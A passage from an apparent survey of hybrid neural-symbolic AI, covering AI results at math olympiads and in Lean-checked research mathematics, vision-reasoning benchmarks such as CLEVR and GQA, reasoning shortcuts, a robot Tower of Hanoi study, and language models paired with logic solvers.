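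DeepMind tried AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of AlphaGeometry, on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Together the programs solved four of the six problems, which are worth seven points each, and scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved a number theory problem and two algebra problems, one of which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 proved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither program solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

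However, AlphaProof worked under much easier conditions than a contestant. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours each, while AlphaProof took up to three days. It spent much of that time training on millions of variations of the problem it was trying to solve. People had also translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the machine translation used for training was not yet good enough for the exam.

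### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

A year later, neither handicap remained, and the systems no longer used a proof checker. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini read the 2025 problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's entry also worked in ordinary language. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to Willison's blog post of the same title. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (Express Tribune, 2025) describes both entries as general-purpose reasoning models.

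The formal systems did well that year too. Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, builds a proof out of many smaller lemmas and revises them using Lean's error messages. It proved four of the six problems during the official window, earning a silver-level score, and a fifth later. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, combines a Lean proof search, a language model that sketches arguments in English, and a geometry solver. It proved five problems, the same number as Google and OpenAI, and supplied proofs that a computer could check.

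General models matched the best hybrids in 2025, while being faster and needing no translation. However, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, warned that the organisation could not validate how much computing power they used, whether humans were involved or whether the results were reproducible, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Both companies received the problems only after the students' exam, and Xiaohongshu sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, then unofficially tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the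 start-up Axiom Math on the same problems, and reported 42 out of 42 for all four, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026). Axiom's prover works in Lean and the others are general models, so the IMO can no longer separate the two approaches, since both reach the maximum score.

Specialised hybrids have kept improving in geometry. One of them, TongGeometry, combines a neural network with tree search. Its developers say in Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) that it outperformed its American rivals on olympiad geometry in less than half the time and on simpler hardware. It also generates problems, three of which appeared in selection exams and olympiads in China and the United States. But geometry is at most a third of an olympiad, and a specialist system can add little at the frontier when a general model can already do the whole exam.

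The first reading of this record is therefore right about the olympiad, where general models overtook specialised hybrids. A system can now get full marks without a symbolic component, so the olympiad no longer counts as a hybrid success under the middle rule, as it did for about a year from 2024.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Contest problems have short, known solutions. In frontier research, nobody knows the answer in advance, proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and the few people able to check them may need months. A checker is far more useful there, though in some cases it only certifies a proof and doesn't help find it.

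| Result in 2026 | New mathematics? | When Lean came in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Yes | About a month after the announcement |
| AxiomProver's research proofs | Yes | During the search |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result | Yes | For 17 hours after the agents had their answer |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Yes | About 45% came with some Lean code |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | No | Throughout the 11-day run, then in a full recheck |
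| Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups | No | Throughout, since translation into Lean was the task |

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a prominent advocate of Lean, recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that his first question was whether the counterexample had been formalized in Lean, and it had not. On June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization, for which OpenAI's Sol model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. The checker had no part in finding the counterexample, at least not while the model was working on the problem.

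By September, formalization had become much faster. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. The agents found after about 88 hours that they can, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Lean therefore served as a certificate for an answer the agents had already found. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day it was announced. A rival team, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had also used Lean to verify their own blow-up proof for the simpler Euler equations, Scientific American reports.

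Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, translates a problem from English into Lean and looks for a proof there. As it searches, a separate checker verifies every step. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that in some cases the system has solved an open research problem this way in roughly 24 hours. People write the readable explanation afterwards. According to a timeline published by Lean's developers, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus, the successor to its own prover, in May, along with autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by Erdős. Provers of this kind still produce new mathematics, but the most famous results of the year came from general models.

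#### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August, Anthropic used a learned model to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the best-documented example of a model and a checker working together at scale. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in 1995, but people in the field had expected the translation to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents finished in 11 days, using a general-purpose model and about six billion tokens of output. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

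The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. Later attempts succeeded with a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. An agent takes one statement, proves it on the assumption that some simpler statements hold, and submits the proof. Lean accepts or rejects it. The simpler statements then become open tasks, and the process repeats until everything rests on results already in Mathlib.

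Lean never accepts a proof of a false statement, but it also doesn't detect that a statement is false, so an agent might spend days trying to prove one. To prevent this, other agents usually reviewed each statement before work on it began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a case from the last day in which one reviewer approved a false lemma and another agent caught the error by computing an example that the first had only argued about. The reviews saved time, and Lean's kernel ensured that the reviewers' mistakes could not reach the final theorem.

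Two proofs that rely on each other can both pass when checked one at a time, even though together they prove nothing. The team therefore recompiled the whole tree of 29,511 theorems elsewhere and confirmed that it had no circular dependencies and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Humans occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

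Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code independently. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thought we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. That seems fair, since mathematicians already believed the theorem. But if formalizing a proof of this size takes under two weeks, lack of labour is no longer a good reason to leave an important proof unchecked.

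Similarly, Axiom Math's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, as Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages across many papers. The file containing the theorem's statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code.

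#### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 6 release shows that AI can produce proofs faster than anyone can certify them. It contained 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized findings might contain errors, and estimated that each result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

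Buzzard writes in the same Xena blog post that around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) gave an earlier count of 162 manuscripts verified in Lean, or 22%. The gap may partly reflect later additions, but a manuscript can also include Lean code without having its main theorem verified.

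More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the model could evidently do research without a finished formal proof. That weakens any claim that these discoveries depend on a proof checker, though a checker may still have helped during the work or in training.

### How much general models owe to the checker

The second reading of the record is that exact checking survived inside general AI, where developers use it to train models and people rely on it to trust the output. The evidence about training is limited. Marra and colleagues state that theorem provers and proof checkers supply training signals for frontier models, but don't measure the benefit. Luong and Lockhart describe training the 2025 Gemini model with reinforcement learning that could draw on theorem-proving data, which may have included proofs in English.

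There is good circumstantial evidence that developers train general models against the Lean kernel. A general model cannot write millions of lines of valid Lean without having learned the language somewhere, and the kernel provides an automatic reward that takes little compute and is very hard to cheat, so it would be odd for a developer to ignore it. It is much harder to tell how much this training improves a model's ordinary mathematical reasoning, and the 2025 results in English are not enough to determine that.

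Anthropic reports that writing Lean also seems to help Claude find new results. The model often formalizes parts of an argument while still working on it, and uses them to test its hypotheses, much as it might run a numerical simulation. This evidence is tentative because Anthropic gives no comparison with the same model working without Lean. A run with the checker switched off, like the games AlphaGo Zero played without search, would show whether Lean helps.

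The evidence on trust is much stronger. For a new result about the Riemann zeta function, Claude first had other agents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and re-prove the result from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work while a colleague wrote a Lean version with Claude. Willison (2026) quotes the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which also mentions a formalization "without assumptions". Individual mathematicians are also checking work this way. Taylor offers instructions that anyone with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own paper. This looks a lot like outcome (b) in the forecast, with end-to-end models at the frontier and verifiers checking their output, though so far only in a field with unusually clear rules.

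A certificate shows only that a proof is correct. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that in August OpenAI published ten advances on long-standing problems, each costing less than $2,000, with formalizations in Lean 4. Two mathematicians then complained that some of the papers reused earlier arguments without credit. They noticed this by reading the papers, as Vidmar points out, and no proof checker would have found it.

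### Which theorem did Lean check?

If a theorem is formalized incorrectly, a proof can be valid at every step and still establish the wrong thing. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice this mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the author accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem becomes trivially true, and a prover optimized to find proofs will find the trivial one, which the kernel will accept.

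The OpenAI manuscripts have a more mundane version of the problem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would have wrongly assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

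A formal proof of a paper's main theorem may verify less of the paper than readers assume. On December 5 OpenAI released six manuscripts on exotic four-spheres, which are spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. A single example disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal proof uses a different argument from the lead manuscript and leaves out the result that there are infinitely many such spaces. So the conjecture is false, but mathematicians still have to read the manuscripts to find out whether the published arguments work.

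Software can close part of the gap. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with potentially malicious code and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the intended statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement. The independent checker matters because Lean has had a soundness bug, which could in principle let a false theorem through. Comparator confirmed that Anthropic's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was the same as Mathlib's.

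A person still has to get the trusted file right, and how hard that is depends on how many definitions the statement needs. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line about whole numbers. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Axiom Math's classification theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

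Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had left out one of the exceptional groups, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false, so the system could not have proved it. But the proof would not have exposed a definition that was too broad, because accidentally including groups that don't belong on the list would only have made the theorem easier to prove.

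A proof's length is a poor guide to how much one can trust it. Nobody needs to read Anthropic's 13 million lines, because the kernel checks them and the final claim is short. But a person does need to read the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification, and AI can now write such definitions faster than experts can read them.

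## Vision: learned perception feeding symbolic programs

A vision system must convert a camera's pixels into statements such as "there is a red cube here" before it can apply exact rules. Lean doesn't need this step because its input is already symbolic. Since 2012, neural networks have done the conversion.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet challenge with a neural network that learned its own visual features from pixels. Entrants learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The network missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features.

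This is one of the clearest cases of Sutton's bitter lesson. Builders of hybrid systems accepted it and left perception to neural networks, keeping exact rules for the reasoning that follows.

### How many red cubes are left of the sphere?

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a hybrid called NS-VQA that answers such questions in three stages. First, a vision network finds the objects in the picture and writes down their properties. For an invented scene, a simplified version of its table might look like this:

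| Object | Shape | Colour | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sphere | Blue | 6 |
| 2 | Cube | Red | 2 |
| 3 | Cube | Red | 4 |
| 4 | Cube | Red | 9 |
| 5 | Cylinder | Red | 3 |

A second network then translates the question into a program:

```
scene → filter_shape[sphere] → unique → relate_left
      → filter_color[red] → filter_shape[cube] → count
```

Finally, ordinary Python code runs the program on the table. It loads all five objects, keeps the sphere, and collects the objects to its left, which are 2, 3 and 5. All three are red and two of them are cubes, so the answer is 2.

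If the vision network had labelled object 3 purple, the answer would have been 1, even though every step of the program would have run correctly. The program could not have detected the mistake, though a person could have found it by comparing the table with the picture. When the steps of a program don't fit together, NS-VQA picks an answer at random. That makes sense in a benchmark, where a blank scores nothing, but a system built for assurance should refuse to answer.

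### The CLEVR test

Yi and colleagues tested NS-VQA on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, each paired with machine-written questions. Its training set has 70,000 images and about 700,000 questions, according to *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020). The objects come in three shapes, two materials and eight colours, and the questions follow 90 templates.

The first hybrids to do well on CLEVR were neural module networks. They also turn a question into a program, but each step is a small neural network instead of exact code. The program determines only how the small networks are connected, so the result of each step is harder to read. Competing end-to-end models have no program. In FiLM, the question adjusts how the vision layers process the picture. MAC applies a series of learned attention steps. MDETR (Kamath, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is a transformer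 that processes the question and the picture together and locates the objects the text mentions.

| System | Type | CLEVR accuracy | Programs used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | Module network | 83.7% | About 700,000 |
| IEP | Module network | 96.9% | About 700,000 |
| FiLM | End-to-end | 97.6% | None |
| MAC | End-to-end | 98.9% | None |
| MDETR | End-to-end | 99.7% | None |
| NS-VQA | Hybrid with exact execution | 99.8% | 270 |

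People scored 92.6%. NS-VQA needed very few example programs, though its accuracy fell to 74.4% with only 90. But its vision network learned from 4,000 images labelled with the outline and properties of every object, and FiLM and MAC needed no such labels. After training on the 270 programs, NS-VQA also trained on the ordinary questions and answers, with a reward for each correct answer. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes later hybrids that learned without any example programs.

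Two variations on CLEVR exposed weaknesses in NS-VQA. In one, people wrote their own questions about the same pictures, and NS-VQA scored 67.8%, while MAC reached 81.5% and MDETR 81.7%. In the other, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow during training, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. The test swapped the two palettes. NS-VQA's vision network had learned to recognise shapes by their colour, so its score dropped from 99.8% to 63.9%, below FiLM's 78.8%.

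Yi and colleagues fixed this without changing the rest of the system by training a separate shape recogniser on greyscale images, which raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4%. This is an advantage of the hybrid design, because an end-to-end network has no separate shape recogniser to replace. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and the near-perfect score on the original test did not reveal it.

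### Why the lead disappeared on photographs

Hudson and Manning (2019) built GQA, a harder test based on 113,000 real photographs, with a vocabulary of 2,690 classes of objects, properties and relations. They reported 89.3% accuracy for people and 54.1% for strong models of the time. A network given only the questions reached 42.1% by exploiting patterns in them.

Each photograph also has a human-made scene graph, which lists the objects in the picture, their properties and their relationships, such as "cup on table". Researchers can test a hybrid's reasoning alone by giving it this graph instead of the photograph. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, and their hybrid answered 96% of the questions correctly.

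*Graphhopper* (Koner, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each kind of perception error reduces accuracy. Its system learns to move from object to object in the scene graph until it reaches the answer.

| What the system receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-made scene graph | 92.3% |
| True objects and properties, predicted relations | 81.4% |
| Everything predicted from the photograph | 56.7% |

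Mistakes about relations lowered the score by 11 points, and mistakes about objects and their properties lowered it by another 25. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the predicted graphs covered only 77% of the things that appeared as answers in the training questions.

Small errors add up quickly in such a pipeline. Suppose a question depends on five facts and errors are independent. If the vision network gets each fact right 99.9% of the time, which is close to its accuracy on CLEVR, it gets all five right 99.5% of the time. At 95% per fact, it gets all five right 77% of the time.

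An end-to-end network can sometimes get around a missing fact. Amizadeh and colleagues give the example "What is behind the broken wooden chair?" If the picture has only one chair, a network can ignore its doubts about whether the chair is broken, whereas an exact filter for broken chairs may return nothing. Their own system reduces this problem by keeping probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. If aᵢ is the probability that object i fits a description, the probability that at least one object fits is

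1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.8, so the system can still answer "yes" without being sure of either object. However, its answers are now only as reliable as the network's probabilities.

By 2021 neither approach had a clear lead on GQA. Kamath and colleagues list scores of 64.7% for VinVL, a transformer pre-trained on 5.65 million images; 63.2% for the Neural State Machine, which reasons over a predicted scene graph; and 62.5% for MDETR. They conclude that methods trained on CLEVR's programs tend to dominate on CLEVR but fail to generalise beyond synthetic data.

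### Letting a language model write the program

NS-VQA could recognise only the properties in its training labels and run only the operations its designers had written. VisProg (2022) and ViperGPT (2023) loosened both limits by having a language model write the program and filling in the steps with ready-made vision models. VisProg showed GPT-3 a few instructions with matching programs and asked it to write the next one. ViperGPT gave Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, a list of Python functions for tasks such as finding objects and estimating depth. For the question about cubes, the code might be:

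```
def answer(image):
    sphere = image.find("sphere")[0]
    cubes = image.find("red cube")
    return len([c for c in cubes
                if c.horizontal_center < sphere.horizontal_center])
```

Neither system needed training for the task, and *ViperGPT* (2023) reports the best GQA accuracy of any model not trained on that dataset. However, one of its functions passes simple questions, such as what animal is in the picture, to BLIP-2, an end-to-end model. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) found that ViperGPT depends heavily on example programs that people wrote for each dataset.

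The language model was another source of error. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) includes results for LEFT, a hybrid that runs logical programs on pictures. On puzzles built from CLEVR scenes, LEFT scored 92% with correct programs and 75% with programs written by a language model.

General models have since taken over much of this work. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, zoom and rotate a picture while reasoning about it. It is a hybrid only under the loose counting rule, which accepts any exact tool.

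A recent test in simulated homes suggests that a larger symbolic part still helps. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model searches the home for the few facts that matter to a task and writes them in a formal planning language. A symbolic planner then works out the actions. The combination succeeded on 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another, far more than when the models chose actions directly from what they saw. The advantage held at every model size tested. But actions in a simulator have exact, known effects, which is the best case for a planner.

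### Trained perception against prompted perception

If a general model can supply the symbols, training a specialized network to do so may no longer be worthwhile. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea against Scallop, a leading framework for training hybrids.

Scallop's rules use a language based on Datalog, a logic language for databases. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, explain that its reasoning is differentiable, meaning the system can calculate how a small change in each perceived symbol would affect the final answer. It can therefore use errors in the answer to correct the vision network. For example, Scallop can learn to read handwritten digits with only their sums as labels. It also saves time by considering only the most probable combinations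 of symbols, whereas the older framework DeepProbLog searches them all.

Stein and colleagues kept the symbolic program in both arms of the experiment and swapped only the trained network for a general model prompted with a few examples. The study therefore compares two kinds of hybrid, so a win for the general model doesn't show that end-to-end learning works better than a hybrid.

The five tasks were adding five handwritten digits (Sum5), evaluating handwritten arithmetic (HWF5), working out family relationships from a text (CLUTRR), answering CLEVR questions, and identifying plants from their leaves (Leaf). The general models included four open families, along with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, measured in billions of parameters, show the effect of scale:

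| Source of the symbols | Sum5 | HWF5 | CLUTRR | CLEVR | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with Scallop | 97.5% | 96.6% | 40.0% | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 7.5% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 59.5% | 3.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 79.0% | 25.0% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.5% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | – | – | – | 50.9% |

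The largest models beat Scallop on CLUTRR and CLEVR but not on the other three tasks. Larger models usually scored higher, with some odd exceptions. For example, InternVL's accuracy on handwritten arithmetic fell from 14% with the 38B model to 0% with the 78B model.

The gap on Sum5 is smaller when measured by individual digits. If errors are independent and rarely cancel out, Gemini's 81.5% on sums implies it read about 96% of digits correctly, compared with 99.5% for Scallop's network. The CLEVR result is also less impressive than it looks, because Scallop was a weak baseline there. NS-VQA had reached 99.8% on that dataset seven years earlier, though with much more detailed labels.

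Stein and colleagues argue that some of Scallop's remaining lead is spurious. When they added noise to the images, too little to bother a human reader, the trained hybrid lost 21 points on handwritten arithmetic and the prompted one lost 6. They also examined the questions that Scallop got right and the prompted Gemini hybrid got wrong. Scallop had identified the right symbols in 14% of these cases on CLEVR, 16% on Leaf and none on CLUTRR. In one family story, it output an unsupported fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which happened to produce the right answer.

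The Leaf figure is the least reliable because it rests on the opinions of ten people who often disagreed with one another. On texture, they agreed barely more than chance would predict. These percentages cover only the disputed questions, so they don't mean that Scallop's symbols are usually wrong.

The study makes a good case against training perception from scratch inside a hybrid when a general model can already recognise the concepts. Stein and colleagues accept that training may still be necessary in specialised fields with little public data, or where only a small model will fit. The study also makes a good case for keeping the program. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered CLEVR questions by reasoning in words, it did worse than when it passed its observations to the program, and its accuracy was less stable as questions grew more complex. That model is old by now, so the size of the gap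 today is uncertain. Stein and colleagues say it is still hard to decide which symbols and which program a new problem needs.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Scallop's invented family tie is an example of a reasoning shortcut, in which a system follows its rules and gives correct answers while its symbols mean the wrong thing. The driving system that labels pedestrians as red lights is another example. Its rule is to stop for either, and its training data record only whether the car should have stopped.

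| Scene | Labels the network learned | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Neither | Go, correct | Go, correct |
| Red light | Red light | Stop, correct | Go, correct |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop, correct | Go, **wrong** |
| Both | Red light | Stop, correct | Go, **wrong** |

Nothing in the car's training data could have revealed the fault. In each of the three scenes where the car must stop, the network can label the scene as containing a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the rule still gives the right decision. The network can therefore get a perfect score with any of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 labelings, only one of which is correct. More data of the same kind would not rule out any of the other 26. Adding the ambulance's correct decisions would reduce the 27 to four.

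Marra and colleagues give an even simpler case. A network takes in three handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can always satisfy this rule by reading every digit as zero, because 0 + 0 = 0.

The direct remedy is to label some of the symbols, which gives up some of the saving in human work that made hybrids attractive. Even labels are not always enough. NS-VQA had labels for every shape and still learned to read colour instead, because shape and colour always went together in its training pictures. A proof about the stopping rule cannot show that the symbols are right, because it would hold for all 27 labellings, including the one that would make an ambulance drive into a pedestrian. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests on scenes where the concepts appear separately.

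### The Tower of Hanoi robot

In 2026, a robot study from Tufts University became a popular argument for hybrids. The university's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* reports that a hybrid solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for standard models, and used 1% as much energy to train. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus took this as support for combining different tools for different jobs.

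The primary paper, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), describes a narrower experiment, run entirely in simulation. A robot arm had to move a stack of numbered blocks from one platform to another, one at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The end-to-end baseline was π0, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations and also tested a second version that received the correct next move from a planner.

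The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, with human labels marking the state before and after each move. It inferred the rules of the puzzle from these. At test time, a detector located the blocks, a symbolic planner chose the sequence of moves, and small trained networks carried them out.

| Task | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
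| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

The planner seems to explain little of the three-block result. Three blocks take at least seven moves. If π0 succeeds at each move 87% of the time, it should complete all seven about 38% of the time (0.87⁷), close to the 34% it achieved. So its main problem was poor execution of movements, which Duggan and colleagues also blame for most failures. The version with a perfect plan executed movements even less reliably and never finished. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that π0 alone had partly memorised the three-block sequence.

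The four-block game takes 15 moves, and π0 should complete it about 12% of the time if it chose the right moves. It never succeeded, and appeared to repeat the three-block solution. This is better evidence for the hybrid's explicit rules, although π0's training included no four-block games and even the version given correct instructions failed.

The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of symbolic planning. The hybrid also had a dedicated block detector and movement networks that received positions relative to the gripper. A fairer test would connect the same planner to an end-to-end model that moves blocks reliably. The study also tested only one puzzle with exact rules and one open model from 2024. The energy saving is large and probably real for a robot that does one job all day, but a general robot model can spread the energy used to train it over many jobs.

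End-to-end robot models can learn long tasks. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise one such model's success rate on a standard set of long simulated tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. These tasks don't include the Tower of Hanoi, so the result doesn't overturn the Tufts comparison, but it shows how much a weakly trained baseline can understate what end-to-end models can do.

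Newer hybrids build on such robot models instead of replacing them. *NS-VLA* (2026) splits an instruction into simple steps and tracks which one the robot is on. On a real arm, it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for an end-to-end model. *SkipVLA* (2026) gives part of the movement to a classical planner. In real pick-and-place tasks, this cut energy use by 29% with one robot model and 52% with another, and improved success rates.

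## Language: rules, solvers and tools around language models

Sentences, unlike photographs, already consist of symbols, but they are still hard to handle with exact rules because words are ambiguous and people leave much of what they mean unsaid. For decades, researchers tried to write down the missing rules and facts by hand.

### Translation, Cyc and Watson

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Later rule-based systems were far larger, but their builders kept finding exceptions. From the late 1980s, IBM researchers instead used statistics from a large collection of translated sentences to estimate which words corresponded. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's work on speech recognition, joked that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. *The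 human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes this joke as an early form of Sutton's lesson.

Neural networks then replaced the statistical systems. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. On a standard English-to-French test, a statistical system scored 33.3, a neural network scored 34.8 in 2014, and the first transformer scored 41.8 in 2017. Google switched to neural translation in 2016 and reported that the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than its statistical one. Translation is a clear loss for hybrids, because the neural systems had no grammar rules or dictionary.

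The most ambitious attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. According to Scientific American, it now holds more than 25 million axioms, such as "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile". An inference engine can derive from these two that seeing your child would make you smile. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea", since not everyone loves their children. People found some uses for Cyc, and it inspired Google's Knowledge Graph, but the general language ability of today's chatbots came from training neural networks on text.

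IBM's Watson did better on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which it won in 2011 with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for two of the show's greatest champions. Watson combined more than a hundred techniques for finding and scoring possible answers, and learned how much weight to give each score. It was a hybrid, but hand-built knowledge contributed little. IBM's engineers reported that Watson could look up the answer in a curated database for fewer than 2% of clues. Its success did not carry over easily to medicine, and a Texas cancer centre shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million.

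### From a puzzle to logic and back

Lenat's staff had to write Cyc's logic by hand. A language model can write the logic for one problem at a time, and an exact solver can then do the reasoning. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built such a system, *Logic-LM*. The following puzzle is a simplified version of one of theirs.

Karen binge-watches every popular show. She downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. She has not downloaded *Black Mirror*. Is *Black Mirror* popular?

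The language model translates the text into logic:

```
∀x (Popular(x) → Binge(karen, x))
∀x (Binge(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))
¬Download(karen, blackMirror)
Question: Popular(blackMirror)
```

Here ∀x means "for every x", → means "implies", ↔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not". The solver can test the claim by assuming it is true and looking for a contradiction. By the first line, if *Black Mirror* were popular, Karen would binge-watch it. By the second, she would then download it, which contradicts the third. The claim is therefore false, and a final step translates this result back into English.

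If the model leaves Karen out of the third line and writes *Download(blackMirror)*, the solver rejects the translation because *Download* has two arguments in one line and one in another. Logic-LM returns the error message to the model, which tries again.

A subtler mistake produces no error message. If the model translates the second line so that downloading implies binge-watching but not the reverse, the contradiction disappears and the solver returns "uncertain". Pan and colleagues saw this limit on one set of expert-written problems. With error messages, 85.8% of GPT-4's translations ran, up from 79.9%, but the accuracy of those that ran did not improve.

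Even so, on four of the five tests, GPT-4 did better with the solver than with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in words before answering.

| Test | GPT-4, reasoning in words | GPT-4 with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (machine-written deductions) | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter (machine-written, more varied) | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| FOLIO (expert-written) | 70.6% | 78.9% |
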